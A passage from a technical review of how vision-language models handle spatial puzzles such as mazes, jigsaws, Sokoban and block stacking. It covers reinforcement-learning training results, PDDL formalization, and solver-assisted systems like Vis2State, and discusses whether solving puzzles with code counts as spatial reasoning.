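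Images probably explain little of Astra's failure with switches, although they were a serious obstacle for the older models. Astra hit a wall on only 7% of its forward moves, so it could read the layout. It also noticed the switches, since it tried to pick them up. It cannot have overlooked an open gate, because it never toggled a switch while standing on it and so no gate opened. Astra can evidently manage without object names, since the text boards of ARC-AGI-3 do not provide them either.

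Memory is a more likely cause. At this level of effort, changing the setup alone raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 by 39 points, and MultiNet gives a model less memory than even the standard setup. Its text summary lists what has happened to keys, doors and switches, but apparently not failed attempts, since 472 of Opus 5.5's 2,599 prompts were identical to the one before. A summary that included failed attempts would have grown with every useless action. After four moves, the model no longer has a record that picking up the circle did nothing, so it may try it again.

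A longer memory might not be enough, though. When prompts were identical, the last three pictures usually all showed the same failed action, yet Opus 5.5 often repeated it. Chat history also lowered the older models' scores in the preliminary test, from 27 mazes to 15.

**The number of attempts** also differs. Opus 5.5 took an average of 52 actions per maze on MultiNet before it finished or the program stopped it. Some of the notes that ARC Prize quotes from Astra come from more than 200 moves into a game, including one from move 708. The 25 published ARC-AGI-3 games have 183 levels in total, so a rule found on one level can help a model on the next, whereas it starts each MultiNet maze afresh.

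The 35 failures are therefore closer to one missed discovery than to 35 separate pieces of evidence that Astra can't discover rules. In every maze, Astra had to work out from scratch that a switch responds to a player standing on it. The simplest check would be to let it play the mazes in sequence, still from images but with its memory kept between them, and see whether it ever toggles the first switch.

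## Training on puzzles and handing the search to a program

The adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3 changed what a model remembers. Researchers have also tried two bigger changes, training the model on puzzles and letting a program do the searching. Both can raise scores and test explanations of why a model fails. For instance, if a model fails a maze but succeeds once a program does the search, it must have read the board well enough.

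### Rewards that a program can check

Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards the model for its own better attempts. Puzzles suit reinforcement learning because a game engine can score any answer and generate new boards without limit.

The three main experiments below all use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model answers the same puzzle several times, and the method compares each answer with the others. If answer k earns the reward rₖ, its advantage is

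Aₖ = (rₖ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of eight attempts at a maze succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the other seven earn 0. The successful attempt then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that maze.

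This is a serious problem for hard puzzles. A model that solves a puzzle in 1% of its attempts will succeed at least once in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts. Researchers can start with easier boards or give partial credit, for example for each jigsaw piece in the right place.

### From two pieces to four

In *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained four small open models only on the easiest possible jigsaw, a photograph cut in half. They shuffled the halves and asked the models how the two had been arranged. They then tested the models on the same kind of question about two pieces from larger jigsaws. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after training when they answered without reasoning first.

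| Model | 2 pieces in a line | 3 in a line | 4 in a line | 2×2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 → 98.9% | 49.6 → 65.9% | 54.2 → 53.9% | 13.2 → 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.2 → 98.8% | 48.3 → 66.0% | 48.6 → 53.2% | 13.7 → 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 50.9 → 98.6% | 53.6 → 65.0% | 46.9 → 53.5% | 9.6 → 12.3% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 51.0 → 99.3% | 48.5 → 63.2% | 53.5 → 53.4% | 10.9 → 12.9% |
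| *Guessing* | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

The skill carries over only weakly to puzzles with three pieces and hardly at all to those with four, although the researchers conclude that it does carry over to larger puzzles. A model that had learned to match the edges of touching pieces, and guessed about pieces that don't touch, would score 83% with three pieces in a line and 75% with four.

The models may have learned only to detect a break in the middle of the picture, which is enough with two pieces because two halves in the right order form the original photograph. With more pieces, the shuffled picture is rarely intact, so this shortcut stops working.

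Later jigsaw training had a similar limit. The models that Li, Yang and colleagues trained for *JigShape* were nearly perfect on 4×4 puzzles but poor on 8×8 ones, even though their training included larger puzzles.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tested their models on four other sets of questions about images, mostly about counting, position and depth. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average barely changed, from 80.0% to 80.1%, while the 3B version's rose from 69.6% to 73.2%. InternVL2.5-2B's average rose ten points, but mainly because its score on a counting test with only 200 images rose from 51.0% to 83.5%. It gained an average of 2.4 points on the other three tests.

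When the 7B model had to reason in writing before answering, training raised its average from 65.6% to 72.0%. The untrained model scored 80.0% when it answered directly, so the gain doesn't necessarily show better reasoning. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 check the 3B model's reasoning against its answers during training. The answers became more accurate, but the reasoning matched them less and less. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so training didn't penalize a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer.

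Reinforcement learning still did better than training a model to copy answers. Supervised training on the same jigsaws left the 3B model's average on the four other tests at 69.5%, and GridProbe's fine-tuning on solved Sokoban levels was similarly disappointing.

### Practice on twenty games

Training on many games at once should make narrow shortcuts less useful. In *Game-RL*, Tong, Tang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write the code for most of 30 games, including Sokoban, Sudoku and tangrams. Programs built on that code then generated questions with known answers, such as where the Sokoban player ends up after a list of moves, or the fewest moves needed to solve a level. The researchers trained three models on 5,000 questions from 20 of the games, then tested them on the other ten games and on seven general tests of mathematics, charts and other images.

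| Model | Games in training | Unseen games | General tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 → 32.1% | 27.1 → 30.5% | 50.0 → 52.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 22.2 → 29.4% | 20.1 → 23.9% | 45.8 → 48.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.5 → 33.1% | 27.6 → 28.8% | 54.2 → 56.1% |
| *People* | 84.8% | 81.6% | – |
| *Guessing* | 11.9% | 9.7% | 14.8% |

The models didn't come close to mastering the games they were trained on, which may be because they trained too little. They generated 12 answers to each question, about 60,000 in total across 20 games. The jigsaw models generated about a million answers to a single kind of question when they were trained without reasoning.

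The gains on general tests were small, but all three models improved. Game questions were about as useful as ordinary mathematics questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training on 5,000 game questions raised the general average by 2.4 points, compared with 2.9 points for 8,000 mathematics questions. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning on simple arcade games such as *Snake* improved a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics questions with images.

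Whether the models learned to reason about space is less certain. A spatial skill should help more with new games than with charts and mathematics, but the gains were similar, and InternVL3-8B gained less on new games than on the general tests. Tong and colleagues compared 140 of InternVL2.5-8B's answers to general questions before and after training. Its reading of the image improved in 19 cases and worsened in 8. Its reasoning in text improved in 12 and worsened in 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

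Some of the improvement may not come from the games. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that random rewards can raise scores nearly as much as correct ones, perhaps by bringing out abilities a model already has. Researchers could measure how much the games contribute by training a copy of each model on the same game questions with random rewards.

In the first version of the paper, Tong, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe mistakes that resemble those in mazes and Sokoban. When a rule had to apply several times in a row, models often repeated its first application. They also failed to keep track of changes they had made to the board and were bad at ruling out unpromising moves.

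### Learning to plan in pictures

The largest gains on trained puzzles came from a model that uses no language. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Planning*, started with LVM-7B, which had been trained only on images and video. The model is given a picture of the board and draws the board after each move until the player reaches the goal. The tests were mazes, FrozenLake (a grid with holes to avoid) and MiniBehavior, in which the player has to carry a printer to a table.

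The model first trained on random walks, from which it learned to draw legal moves without preferring any of them. During reinforcement learning, a program then compared each new picture with the previous one to identify the move. The reward was 1 for a move that brought the player closer to the goal, 0 for any other legal move, and −5 for an illegal change to the picture. The model therefore got useful feedback on single moves long before it could finish a puzzle.

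A puzzle counts as solved in this table only if the route is as short as possible.

| Model and output | Training on these puzzles | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | None | 72.0% | 21.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text | None | 8.2% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text | Supervised | 68.6% | 60.9% | 31.3% |
| LVM-7B, pictures | Supervised | 75.4% | 59.0% | 33.8% |
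| LVM-7B, pictures | Reinforcement learning | 91.6% | 74.5% | 75.8% |

Most of the advantage of pictures over text in Xu, Li and colleagues' results seems to come from reinforcement learning with a reward for every move. Their best picture model, which was trained this way, beat the supervised text model by an average of 27 points, the result they emphasise. When both models had supervised training, pictures led by only 2.5 points, and the two base models were different.

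The researchers also report that the model handled unfamiliar conditions better after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. The usual tests of whether such a skill improves answers to unrelated questions can't be used here, because LVM-7B can't read a question.

*Scaffolding Minds* (2026) tests a method based on latent visual tokens, vectors that stand in for a picture, on larger boards. On FrozenLake, the trained model scored on average 23 points higher than one with ordinary supervised training, and its accuracy fell more slowly as the grid grew. Latent tokens did not improve results on the off-grid Rush Hour boards of *MentisOculi*, so the benefit may depend on the puzzle or on how the model learns to produce the tokens.

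Another approach uses a text description of the board during training only. In *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (2026), a teacher model receives a correct plan and the coordinates of every hazard, while the student it trains sees only the image. This targets the problem GridProbe measured, where a model plans better from text than from a picture of the same board.

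### Writing the puzzle down for a solver

Training tries to make the model a better planner. The alternative is to have the model describe the puzzle and leave the planning to a program. A common language for such descriptions is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. One file gives the rules: what moves exist, what each one requires and what it changes. A second file gives the particular puzzle. For a blue block standing on an orange one, with the aim of reversing them, its main part could look like this:

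```
(:objects blue orange - block)
(:init (ontable orange) (on blue orange)
       (clear blue) (handempty))
(:goal (on orange blue))
```

A solver then finds the four steps: lift the blue block off, put it on the table, pick up the orange block and place it on the blue one.

*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B. The researchers supplied the rules, so the models wrote only the second file. The tasks included 150 simulated household tasks and 102 arrangements of real blocks, each photographed from four angles by a camera on a robot arm. The block puzzles needed an average of 12 steps. The researchers tried five ways of producing the file, and in some the model first wrote a caption or listed the relations between objects. All five worked better than asking the model for a plan directly.

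Every file was valid PDDL, so the remaining errors were in the content. The models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. In the example above, "clear blue" means that nothing is on top of the blue block. Leaving it out would make every first move illegal, and the solver would report that no plan exists. Swapping the two blocks in the starting position would be harder to notice, because the goal would already be met and the solver would return an empty plan.

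Qwen3-VL-235B did worse on the starting position than on any other part of the file, which suggests it had trouble reading the images. GPT-5.2 described the starting position about as well as the goal, which it read from text.

The title's claim that these models "cannot plan" needs qualifying, because replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to reason about a 12-step plan. The researchers themselves suggest that a lack of reasoning tokens explains the poor results. Without a solver, GPT-6.1 has since solved 82% of the stacked-block pictures in tests by Zhang and colleagues, although those were different pictures.

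A solver doesn't always help either. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) compared using a model to read the scene for a planner with letting the model choose actions itself. The planner worked better on block puzzles, but the model did better on its own in simulated household tasks. They attribute the household result to common sense and the ability to recover from errors, which matter more there than an exact description of the scene.

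### A state and a program in one system

PDDL still requires someone to write the rules. In *Vis2State*, the model writes them too. It first describes the puzzle as a list of named facts, such as the positions of the walls, player, box and goal. It then writes a program that searches for the answer using only this list. The model can check a doubtful fact with tools that enlarge part of the picture, report the colour of a pixel or outline connected areas of one colour. It can correct either the facts or the program without rewriting the other.

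The researchers tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four sets of multiple-choice puzzles. The table also includes results for the model with only the inspection tools, with only the ability to run programs, and with both but not the separate list of facts.

| Test | Model alone | Inspection only | Programs only | Both | Vis2State | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 82.3% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 96.9% | 97.8% | 15.5 |
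| VisualPuzzles | 61.6% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 13.4 |
| VisuLogic | 35.5% | 43.0% | 37.7% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 13.6 |
| PuzzleVQA | 85.2% | 92.1% | 89.5% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 8.1 |

Inspection tools alone helped more than programs alone on all four tests, so misreading the picture seems to have been a bigger obstacle than searching. Separating the facts from the program raised scores by up to another 6 points. GLM-5.3-Flash, a second model, gained between 6.9 and 12.2 points with the full system.

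With the full system, DeepSeek solved every maze in AlgoPuzzleVQA, up from 41%, and every box-pushing puzzle. These boards have flat colours and regular cells, which suit tools that measure colours and positions. Tools did not help models on the off-grid Rush Hour boards of *MentisOculi*.

To check whether the programs used the listed facts, the researchers changed the facts in 400 solved puzzles so that a different answer became correct. The saved programs gave the new answer 98.0% of the time on AlgoPuzzleVQA and 93.5% on PuzzleVQA.

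### An exact search of the wrong board

The box-pushing example from *Vis2State* shows a problem that a program can't fix. B marks the box, F the flag, P the player and # a wall.

```
######
#..#.#
#..B.#
#...F#
#...P#
######
```

The flag is two steps from the box, but the shortest solution takes four pushes (left, down, right, right). The player can't start by pushing the box down, because the wall above it leaves no room to stand. Pushing the box right first doesn't help, because the player then can't reach the cell above it.

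Without tools, DeepSeek missed the wall and placed the flag two cells below the box, and answered two. An exact search would have given the following answers for each combination of these errors:

| Board that the program searches | Fewest pushes |
| --- | --- |
| Correct board | 4 |
| Wall above the box missing | 2 |
| Flag two cells below the box | 4 |
| Both errors | 2 |

With both errors, a perfect search returns the same wrong answer DeepSeek gave. With only the flag misplaced, the search solves the wrong puzzle but still returns the correct answer, so a multiple-choice test would not detect the mistake.

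The researchers' analysis of 1,709 wrong answers by DeepSeek fits this. Vis2State corrected 76% of the errors in search and calculation, but only 55% of the errors in reading the picture and 51% of those in describing the puzzle or its rules. A language model classified most of the errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Some puzzles are also hard to turn into a list of facts. On VisuLogic's questions about spatial relations, Vis2State raised DeepSeek's score only from 37.7% to 39.8%, and GLM's score did not change.

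Some searches are too large even for a program. Vis2State limits each program to three seconds and 256 megabytes of memory, which is plenty for a small maze but too little to list the ten trillion states of the 15-puzzle. The model would have to write a more selective search to solve that puzzle.

### Whether code counts as spatial reasoning

Xu, Li and colleagues argue that once a model has turned a picture into text, the rest is a language problem. By that standard, using a program to search for the solution is even further from spatial reasoning. Breadth-first search works the same way on a maze as on a list of airline connections, and it doesn't use left, right or distance. A model that calls such a program has not shown that it can plan a route.

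The argument for counting solutions that use code as spatial reasoning is that the search is often the easy part. Vis2State gives the model no template for a box-pushing puzzle, so the model has to find the objects, recognise that the player must get behind the box, and express that rule in a form that works on every board. People also use diagrams and written notes for problems they can't hold in their heads. Claude copied mazes into text grids without any program to search them.

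Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different abilities. Solving a puzzle with code is good evidence that the model read the board and understood the rules, at least when the test checks the moves as well as the final number. But it is poor evidence that the model can search or keep track of a changing board by itself.

Whether a model used a solver matters when someone uses its puzzle score to predict how it will do on other tasks. A company that plans routes through a mapped warehouse can run a solver, so the score with tools is relevant. A person who asks a phone assistant whether a sofa will fit round a bend needs a model that can judge shapes from a photograph, and a high maze score obtained with a solver gives little reason to trust the answer.

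If a solver is always available, training a model to read pictures better is worth more than training it to plan. A model that has to act without a solver needs both. Vis2State, which keeps a separate list of facts, wrote 1.7 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the version with the same tools but no list. However, a person can compare the list with the picture and catch a missing wall before anything moves.
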